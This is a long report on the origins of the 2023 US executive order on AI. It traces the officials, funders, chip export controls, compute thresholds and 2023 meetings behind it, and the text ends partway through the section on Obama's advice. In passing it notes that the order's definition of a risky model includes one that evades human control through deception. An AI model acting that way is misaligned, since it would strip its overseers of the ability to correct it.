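# How concerns about catastrophic AI risk shaped the 2023 US Executive Order on AI

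## What the order was, and what would count as influence on it

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. It assigned over 100 tasks across more than 50 federal bodies. It also made companies developing the largest AI models report to the US government, which no earlier order on AI had done. Some of the people who wanted rules of this kind feared that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. It is hard to judge how much of the order came from them without knowing what an executive order is, how officials write one, and what evidence could tie a provision to a person.

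### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. No law defines the term, though nobody seriously disputes the president's power to issue one. The main limit, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, is that an order has legal force only if the president's authority for it comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source authorized it. A later president can revoke an order, Congress can cancel one that rests on powers it delegated, and no order can spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

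Most of Executive Order 14110 needed no special authority, since a president may tell agencies to write guidelines, hire specialists or produce reports. Two parts applied to private companies, and for those Biden relied on specific statutes. He based the reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president prioritize defense-related contracts and allocate materials. Trump had invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

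The other part concerned cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and their foreign customers. For this part, Biden cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives presidents wide economic powers over foreign threats once they declare a national emergency. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Court contrasted tariffs with the act's other powers, which let a president sanction foreign actors or control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. Record-keeping about foreign cloud customers looks much closer to those powers than a tax does, so the ruling probably does little to weaken the legal basis for the cloud rules.

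*Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, required agencies to carry it out within existing law and available funds, and it created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Its definition of "agency" left out the independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

*The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual reason for using an order, which is that Congress had not agreed on legislation. Unlike a bill, which has to win over committees and both chambers in public, an order is shaped by a much smaller group of officials, mostly out of sight. Who those officials are and whom they trust can therefore matter more to the result.

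### The eight policy areas

Safety and security, the subject of Section 4, was one of the order's eight areas. The others were innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists 111 requirements, of which 27 are in Section 4, 29 concern government use of AI, and 21 concern innovation.

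Even Section 4 is mixed. Eleven of its 27 requirements deal with labeling AI-generated content or protecting critical infrastructure and government networks, which people with no particular concern about catastrophe also had reasons to want. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), which divides the whole order into 150 requirements, finds that the largest single issue is hiring AI specialists into government, with 21. But counting requirements gives a report on bank cybersecurity the same weight as a legal duty on the leading AI companies. Williams's *Summary* (2023), written for a privacy group with other priorities, calls that duty perhaps the order's most tangible action. Concerns about catastrophic risk seem to account for a minority of the order's provisions, including some of its most forceful ones.

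### Operations and training compute

The duty on developers depended on a measure of size. An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called *model weights*. During training, a computer feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and each repetition consists of simple arithmetic.

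An *operation* is one step of that arithmetic. The order covers integer operations, which involve only whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which involve numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Both definitions include any "mathematical operation or assignment". An assignment stores a value. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. Hardware speed is a separate measure, given in operations per second.

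A common rule of thumb for language models makes the quantity easier to grasp:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of words or word-pieces in the training text)

Training takes about six operations per weight for each word-piece, about two to produce a guess and about four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on a trillion word-pieces, would therefore take about 6 × 10^23 operations. The order's general reporting threshold was 10^26, roughly 170 times as many. The order also made owners report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that capacity would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, though real clusters run well below that speed.

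More compute has tended to produce a more capable model because it lets developers use more weights and more training text. More weights let the model capture more patterns, and more text gives it more examples to learn them from. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies, found between 2020 and 2022 that prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as developers increased model size and training text together. Each further improvement required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. Better prediction generally brought better performance at tasks such as writing code or answering exam questions.

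Still, the amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely linked to how dangerous the model is. Nobody can tell from an operation count whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and better algorithms or data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Compute appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The order doesn't explain why it bases its threshold on compute, so the reasoning has to come from other sources.

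### Who belongs to the catastrophic-risk community

In this report, the *catastrophic-risk community* means the researchers, officials and funders whose chief concern is that advanced AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control. Some of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The main funder of work on these risks was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The community has no membership list, and accounts of its influence often group together people with very different connections to it.

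Some people have said or written that catastrophic AI risk is their main concern, or have built careers around it. If one of them drafted a provision on loss of control, the motive is reasonably clear.

Other people work or once worked for organizations that the community funded. Open Philanthropy has given money to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and to RAND, a large nonprofit research organization that advises government. Both employ people who study subjects such as semiconductor supply chains or military technology and may have no view on whether AI could escape control. A grant can affect which questions an organization studies and whom it hires, but it is poor evidence of what a particular employee believes, especially after that employee has moved into government and answers to someone else.

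Other officials share some of the concerns but arrived at them independently. Specialists in biological weapons worried about mail-order DNA long before chatbots, and cybersecurity officials had their own reasons to worry about software that finds and exploits flaws. The order uses the term *dual-use foundation model* for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its definition lists biological weapons and cyberattacks alongside a much less traditional danger, that a model could evade human control through deception. An official could be very worried about the first two and still think the third far-fetched.

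Treating all these people as a single bloc exaggerates the community's reach, because almost any national-security provision will then have a "member" connected to it. It can also hide real influence, since an official with no ties to the community may have taken an idea directly from one of its papers. Public statements are the best evidence that someone identifies with the community. Grant records show that a person's employer received money, and an official's earlier work may show that they held a concern before they had any contact with the community.

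### How officials draft an order

The usual procedure for executive orders comes from one that President Kennedy issued in 1962. Whoever proposes an order normally writes the first draft. Insiders say this sponsor "has the pen", according to *A Norm Restored?* by Bale, a former official of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB collects comments on the draft from its own staff and the agencies concerned, then sends out a revised version. Many orders go through at least three drafts. Agency lawyers may argue heatedly over one word, because it can decide what their agency must or may do. The Justice Department then checks the order's form and legality, the White House Staff Secretary circulates it among senior aides, and the president, who seldom intervenes earlier, decides whether to sign.

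Drafters have a good deal of influence in this process. OMB arbitrates between agencies, but according to Bale it treats the sponsor as the real judge of policy disagreements and gives the drafter considerable deference. The sponsor can be outside the White House. *Central Clearance as Presidential Management* (Rudalevige 2020) reports that over 60 percent of orders start in the agencies. Agencies also comment on orders that the White House initiates, and their objections can stop an order. A review of Rudalevige's later book in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reports that dissent within the bureaucracy stopped 37.1 percent of 237 draft orders that presidents never issued, more than any other cause. A sympathetic drafter could therefore get an idea into the text but could not count on keeping it there.

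Outsiders have no formal place in the sequence, but they have long been able to reach a draft through its sponsor or an agency commenting on it. Rudalevige describes how, in 1954, the Department of Agriculture let "the various wool interests" help develop a farm bill, and the budget director complained to the White House that nobody else had reviewed it. Outside help with a text should be treated as ordinary lobbying unless there is evidence that it was more.

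No court would enforce any of these steps, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders without following them. Trump's first White House largely bypassed OMB's review. Bale, writing about the start of the Biden administration, says Biden's White House restored it. The 2023 order therefore most likely took the usual route, but that doesn't establish who drafted each part.

### Four kinds of evidence

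Some claims about influence on the order rest on documents or statements from named sources. Others rest on press reports from unnamed sources, whose position and motives readers cannot check, or on inferences from similar wording. The argument for influence usually depends on one or more of four things: timing, matching text, access to the drafters, and whether the same result could have happened another way.

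Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it is better for ruling out influence than for establishing it. A proposal that nobody had written or voiced by October 2023 cannot have shaped the order. The real cutoff is earlier, since agencies may have settled the relevant paragraph before a paper from late September appeared. But authors often show drafts to officials months before publication, so a paper published after the cutoff could still have had influence. An earlier date is only weak evidence of influence, because many people were proposing AI rules that year and an idea may have been in print for years without any drafter having read it.

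Matching text can be much stronger evidence of influence, depending on how unusual the shared wording is. Many policy documents in 2023 called for "safe and secure" AI, so sharing that phrase shows little. Very few people would independently describe a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", as the order does. An earlier memo with that phrase would point to copying or a common source, but would not show which. The memo's author might have written it at an official's request or taken the language from an official. The lack of a match is only weak evidence against influence, since agencies can reword a sentence over several rounds of comments and keep its idea.

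Evidence of access includes job titles, meeting records, testimony and participants' recollections. It shows that someone had the opportunity to influence a text. Because others defer to sponsors, drafting the text was a far better opportunity than attending a meeting. AI companies, civil rights groups and labor unions also had access to the White House, so a meeting alone does not distinguish one adviser from the others. Recollections can fill in what records leave out, such as who persuaded whom, but participants may have reasons to exaggerate their role or, once the subject has become controversial, to downplay it.

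The hardest thing to establish is whether the order would have been the same without the people in question. No document can show this directly, and the answer may differ for different features of one rule. For example, officials might have required reports from AI developers anyway but taken the exact threshold from one adviser. It helps to check whether a rule has an independent source, as the cloud rules do. On 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which proposed know-your-customer rules requiring cloud providers to check and record who their customers are, in order to counter foreign hackers. Biden's order openly built on it, so the idea of checking foreign customers could have entered the text even if nobody had feared an AI catastrophe. Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose that providers report when a foreign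 customer trains a large AI model, and concern about hackers explains that addition less completely.

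## 2019 to 2022: AI specialists enter the White House

Several officials who worked on AI in the Biden White House in 2023 had arrived in 2021, when the pandemic and Afghanistan took up far more of the administration's attention than AI did. Seven specialists from that period matter most to the order's history, and five of them had held positions at the same research center.

### Seven careers

Jason Matheny founded the center, CSET, at Georgetown University in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. He had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence services. According to CSET, he co-led the White House's 2016 national plan for AI research and sat on the AI committee the White House created in 2018. Having worked with the White House under both Obama and Trump, he would have been a plausible candidate for a technology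 post under Biden even without CSET.

Matheny served under Biden from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He held three titles at once, which placed him in both of the White House bodies that dealt with AI and security, the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Tantum "Teddy" Collins, another of the seven, told Wiblin and Harris (2023) in *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* that OSTP traditionally did more long-range planning. He said the NSC was closer to the decisions of senior leaders but spent more of its time reacting to events.

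Tarun Chhabra may have arrived first. He was the NSC's senior director for technology by mid-February 2021, as CSET's *In Biden World, Economic Policy Is National Security Policy* (2021) noted. He had previously worked at the NSC under Obama. He joined CSET in 2019, according to the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*.

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written books on hacking between states, ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Saif Khan, a former intellectual-property lawyer with two physics degrees, studied semiconductor supply chains there, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*. Collins had spent five years at DeepMind and was a nonresident fellow at CSET.

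Of the other two, Chris McGuire was a career official who had been the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, according to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Chris McGuire*. He had also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018. Jeff Alstott came from IARPA, Matheny's old agency. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) that he had managed IARPA research programs on subjects including AI and biosecurity.

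| Official | Before the Biden White House | Posts in 2021 and 2022 | Where they were in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA; head of CSET from 2019 | NSC and OSTP, March 2021 to June 2022 | Outside government, running RAND since July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC, 2015–2017; Brookings Institution, 2017–2019; CSET, 2019–2021 | NSC senior director by February 2021 | In government, at the NSC until 2025 |
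| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; CSET | White House from 2021, including as an NSC director | In government; White House Special Advisor on AI from June |
| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | NSC director; arrived in 2021 | House committee on China, then the Commerce Department (there by December) |
| Teddy Collins | DeepMind; CSET fellow | OSTP, 2021–2022 | Outside government at first, then back to the White House |
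| Chris McGuire | State Department; AI commission | NSC deputy senior director from 2022 | In government, in the same post until 2024 |
| Jeff Alstott | IARPA program manager | OSTP and NSC, exact dates unclear | Outside government, at RAND by September |

Only Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire were certainly in the executive branch the whole time officials were writing the order. Matheny left sixteen months before Biden signed it. Khan was testifying for the Commerce Department by 13 December 2023, as his *Statement of Saif Khan* (2023) shows. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also lists a job for him in *Saif Khan* with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which didn't exist until January 2023. He probably worked for Congress for part of that year, and it isn't clear whether he joined Commerce before officials finished the order.

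Collins could have returned to the White House well before October 2023. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published on 12 October, he said that he would start a new AI job there in a few weeks, which would mean he missed nearly all the drafting if the interview was recent. But it probably took place around the middle of the year, because he also said that he had left in 2022, about six months earlier, and referred to Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony. His later post was director for technology and national security at the NSC, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*.

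The seven were not equally worried about catastrophe. Matheny and Alstott best fit the description of the catastrophic-risk community. Matheny published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007. Alstott warned senators in 2023 that, without safeguards, advancing AI would eventually let a lone actor start a pandemic that killed millions.

Buchanan came to AI from cyber operations and competition between states, and McGuire from arms control. Collins, who called himself "a bit of a pluralist", thought that people worried about extinction sometimes treated every other concern as trivial. One of his main worries was that AI could entrench autocratic governments. He also told Wiblin and Harris that officials whose work reduced the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons might never describe it as effective altruists would. Five of the seven spent time at CSET, but inferring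 from this that all seven belonged to the community would be a guess in most cases.

### Why computing power seemed to matter most

Buchanan and his colleagues did share a belief that computing power was the key to improving AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he says he became convinced of this between 2018 and 2020, along with the idea that AI would matter greatly in international affairs. His summer 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", argued that Americans should focus on computing power instead of data.

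Many people at the time expected China to do well in AI because its large population and weak privacy protections gave its companies more data. If that was right, the United States could do little about it. The country had more influence over computing power. The most advanced chips came from a handful of companies that relied on American technology, so the US government had some ability to decide who got them.

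Buchanan says that the best technical evidence came in 2020 from Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic. They were then at OpenAI, and the paper was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. It put numbers on the smooth curve that links training compute to prediction error. When developers spend their compute efficiently, the relationship is roughly:

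prediction error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. This relationship held over a very wide range, so a company could estimate what it would get from a larger investment before making it.

The same paper supported Buchanan's point about data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Data therefore mattered more than the 2020 results implied, though developers still needed far more compute to make progress.

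In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. Buchanan says GPT-3 was enough to convince him "and others heading to the Biden administration", but he admits that in 2021 he couldn't prove to people who doubted him that he was right.

People can hold this belief without fearing catastrophe. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China can conclude from it that the government should keep the best chips away from Chinese laboratories. It can also lead someone who fears losing control of AI to think the government should know who is assembling enough chips to train a very powerful model. These two people could work together for years without deciding which worry mattered more.

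### The October 2022 chip controls

The first large policy to come out of this thinking was about China. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced new export controls. *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes them as limits on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers in China.

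Companies now needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on how fast it did arithmetic and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Commerce set the second limit because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Commerce also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Without this rule, the controls would have missed chips designed by American companies but made in Taiwan.

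Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the process began in 2021, when "a small group of us arrived at the White House". He names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Collins and himself. He says Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" when few people cared about AI. Sullivan and other senior staff listened to the group's case and decided in 2022 to act on it.

They didn't get everything they wanted. Buchanan calls his own position "maximalist", and says that Sullivan had to weigh concerns that a specialist could ignore. Other agencies also had to agree. When Buchanan made a point in one meeting, somebody replied that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but this was practice. Buchanan now wishes they had acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, and more aggressively on chipmaking machines. He also wishes the 2022 rule had included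 a measure of how much computing a chip does for its size, which the government added in 2023. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had responded to the original rule by selling China a version of its chip with slower connections but the same arithmetic speed.

This is a participant's account, told three years later, of a policy he is proud of. He also discloses that he now advises Anthropic, which supports chip controls. Other sources are consistent with the outline of his account, but they are hardly independent. McGuire's biography says that he "crafted and implemented" the controls, while Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* says that Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, led the development of export control policy. A team effort would explain why both descriptions give their subjects so much credit.

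Buchanan's explanation of the controls casts doubt on the idea that they were an early victory for people worried about catastrophic AI. He says the policy didn't depend on believing in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The official case rested on what else China could do with the chips, such as modeling nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Buchanan insists that all of this was true, and that the controls were worth having even if AI never became very powerful. He makes a similar point about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and credits Chhabra and Khan for their work on it. People could support that law simply because they wanted a secure supply of chips.

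Still, the controls were partly about AI. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan listed them among the administration's AI policies and noted that they predated ChatGPT. His group's conviction about computing power probably explains why it pushed so early and why the rule targeted the chips that AI developers use. The military arguments help explain how the group persuaded people who didn't share that conviction.

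Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* goes much further and argues that CSET carefully directed the controls. As evidence, it cites senior White House officials' extensive writing, while they were connected with CSET, about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. That evidence is accurate, and Buchanan agrees that the ideas were several years old by the time the government acted. But the article treats people who used to work at CSET as though CSET still controlled them. It also does little to account for the central role of an official like McGuire, who came from the civil service.

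The controls also mattered to the later order in practical ways. They gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, a rule whose scope depended on how fast a chip does arithmetic. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the same bureau later administered the order's reporting rules for AI developers. He also says that in 2021 he most lacked an understanding of how government works, including whom to call, how to run a meeting and how to build a coalition of agencies. He learned much of it from Chhabra. By 2023, the remaining members of the group had already taken one technical and commercially painful policy through the whole process.

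### Who paid Buchanan, and who paid CSET

The group's critics have focused on money, particularly on the law under which Buchanan entered the White House. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state or local governments for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. The borrowed person often stays on the original employer's payroll, and the agency and the employer negotiate whether the government will repay all, some or none of the cost. An outside organization that "pays" a White House official may therefore be subsidizing the government, or only processing a salary that the government repays in full.

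Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in April 2026 indicate that taxpayers, not CSET's donors, funded Buchanan's White House work. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

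Open Philanthropy had helped to fund his work before that. The newspaper reports that CSET got nearly all its money from the foundation at the time, for a total of $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The founding grant, which Open Philanthropy announced in 2019, was $55 million over five years, which implies about $42 million in later awards. Because the founding grant was supposed to last until about 2024, the total is better understood as what Open Philanthropy had committed by 2021 than as what CSET had spent.

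The Examiner's larger suggestion concerns Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred the stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But Buchanan published his argument about computing power in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that he adopted his views to help the company.

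Open Philanthropy more plausibly influenced who was available to hire. The Examiner itself observes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which makes those people's views more prominent. In 2021, few researchers had spent two years studying AI chips and national security full-time, and CSET employed several of them. Open Philanthropy could affect what the new administration heard without instructing any of them.

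### Senator Cruz's objection

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the arrangement a political issue in July 2024. He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In his letter to Commerce, Cruz asked who had done the work required by the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The order had demanded more than 100 actions, and the White House said in April 2024 that agencies had met every deadline so far, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs.

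Cruz suspected that outside organizations had lent the staff to the agencies. Agencies don't have to report such assignments to the government's central personnel office, so the public can't easily count them. Cruz also cited a *New York Post* report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI jobs at the NSC and the Defense and Commerce Departments. From this he concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside, to the disadvantage of smaller competitors.

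The complaint about secrecy is fair. If a law lets an outside body pay someone to work on federal policy, that person's name should be public, and Cruz asked Commerce for a list. His explanation of how agencies met their deadlines is weaker, because the letter mentions other possibilities, such as giving existing employees additional duties. Moskovitz was an investor and philanthropist, so money from him is poor evidence that the large AI companies were directing the staff.

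The letter also has limited bearing on how the order was written, because Cruz asked mainly about people who carried it out after October 2023. He mentioned Collins in a footnote about officials with ties to leading AI companies, because of Collins's years at DeepMind. He didn't claim that Collins or anyone else on loan to the government had drafted any provision.

Buchanan responded to this criticism in a 2026 statement to the Washington Examiner, saying he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the act to bring academics like him into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The reimbursement records support him on who paid. They can't show whether his years at CSET shaped his opinions, but the same question arises about any expert who enters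 government from a university, a company or a law firm.

### The Horizon fellowships

Some of the fellows in such disputes came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's senior director for programs and one of its co-founders had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board. Horizon has placed fellows with the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and members of Congress from both parties. One fellow, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology.

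Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs, and that the host office decides what each fellow works on. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. A watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight, argues that fellows shouldn't work on policies their funders have an interest in, whatever the fellows think. That is a reasonable concern about the program as a whole, but neither the Examiner's article nor Cruz's letter identifies a Horizon fellow who worked on the order.

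## November 2022 to October 2023: how the White House came to write the order

None of the AI specialists who arrived in 2021 was senior enough to make AI a priority for the president. Three officials did that in 2023: Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy; and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP. None came from the catastrophic-risk community. Zients was a business executive who had run the administration's pandemic response. Prabhakar was an engineer who had led the Pentagon's research agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reed had worked in Democratic politics since the 1980s, and Politico's profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* credits him with leading the order's creation.

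### Reed and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Reed had known Biden for a long time. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), he said he had been Biden's chief of staff for almost three years during the Obama administration. He later traveled with Biden as a policy adviser in the 2020 campaign and "sat next to him in the van" for hundreds of miles a day.

Between those jobs, Reed advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, and helped write California's 2018 privacy law. According to Politico's profile, he thought that social media was isolating people and coarsening politics, and that technology executives dismissed such concerns. Tim Wu, who advised the White House on competition, recalls that early in 2021 Reed gave him a handwritten list of technology problems, with AI as the last item.

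The administration's first big public statement on AI was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which OSTP published in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led OSTP for part of that year, worked on it under Reed's guidance. The *Blueprint* focused on software that already shaped decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. It set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they shouldn't discriminate. People should have some control over data about themselves, know when a system is making a decision about them and why, and be able to turn to a human instead.

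The Blueprint was not binding, and Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*, describes it as a call to action without specific enforcement measures. It also took a lighter approach to law enforcement, which alarmed advocates whose main worry was police use of facial recognition. In February 2023, Biden signed an order on racial equity that gave some of the Blueprint's ideas more force by directing agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how automated systems treat different groups. The White House therefore had an approach to AI before ChatGPT changed the debate, and that approach addressed harms that were already happening.

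### Spring 2023: the pause letter and Tristan Harris's visit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of that year, a national privacy bill had failed in Congress. Politico's profile argues that the bill's failure shifted technology policy toward the White House, which could act without Congress. Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, and he and Biden put Reed in charge of developing an AI strategy.

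In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

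The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" also asked governments to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and to help people recognize AI-generated content. The order, signed seven months later, included versions of both measures. The letter may have helped, but others had already proposed these ideas, and Biden never adopted its main demand.

Prabhakar showed Biden ChatGPT in March or April. An interview with her in Ben's Bites dates the demonstration to March, while *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy* (NBC News) and *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) put it in April. The chatbot explained a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware as if to a first grader, then turned it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden also saw fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of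 his dog.

The magazine profile *Arati Prabhakar* suggests that the order might not have happened without her. That is hard to test, but an unnamed official told NBC News that the demonstration made Biden more determined to move quickly. In early April he still sounded unsure in public. When reporters asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be."

Reed was already worried. That spring he invited three people to a meeting from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he had helped set up in 2018. One was Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist known for criticizing social media. The visitors warned that new AI tools would soon be able to exploit software flaws instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. According to a participant Politico didn't name, Harris said society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed, speaking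 on the record, said the meeting hardened his belief that *generative AI*, which produces text, images and sound, could shake the foundations of American life. He was thinking of people's ability to tell "what's real and what's not".

Harris had made his name on the harms of social media, but he also signed the pause letter, so Reed heard from someone who took more extreme risks seriously. Still, the two men had a connection from before the debate over ChatGPT, and Reed describes coming away from the meeting with a fear of deception.

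### Company chiefs in May, critics in June

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fortune (2023). The meeting covered three main topics, according to a White House summary (2023): how open the companies should be about their systems, how to test whether those systems are safe, and how to protect them from attack. Officials also asked the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint.

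The summary lists ten officials, including Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and the president's chief advisers on domestic and economic policy. None of the seven specialists from 2021 is on the list, though staff may have attended without being listed. According to Politico's profile, the administration told the companies to return in a month with ideas for rules, which led to the voluntary commitments they made in July.

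On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it. So did Altman and Amodei, less than four weeks after their visit to the White House. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the fear as one that only outsiders held. Neither the statement nor the pause letter appears in the accounts of the order's origins that Reed gave to Politico and the Associated Press, so their effect on him and Biden is a matter of inference.

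Three weeks later, Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. The American Presidency Project (2023) reproduces the guest list:

- Tristan Harris
- Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition
- Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford
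- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of editing genes
- Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy

None of the eight had built a career around the danger of losing control of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*, the White House said the group included people outspoken about AI's effects on jobs, children and bias. Reed already had ties to at least two of them, having worked with Steyer and helped set up Harris's organization.

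Biden told reporters that social media had already shown what powerful technology could do without safeguards, The Spokesman-Review reported. Industry had access to him on the same trip to San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) reports that the day before, he attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board.

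### Obama's five months of advice

Barack Obama also became involved in June. He and Biden discussed AI by phone and over lunch, and Biden asked him to consult with the White House team. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reports that both men's offices confirmed Obama's role. Aides told NBC News that the two teams were in touch about a dozen times over the next five months, and that Obama gave Zients, Reed and Sullivan his views on the order.

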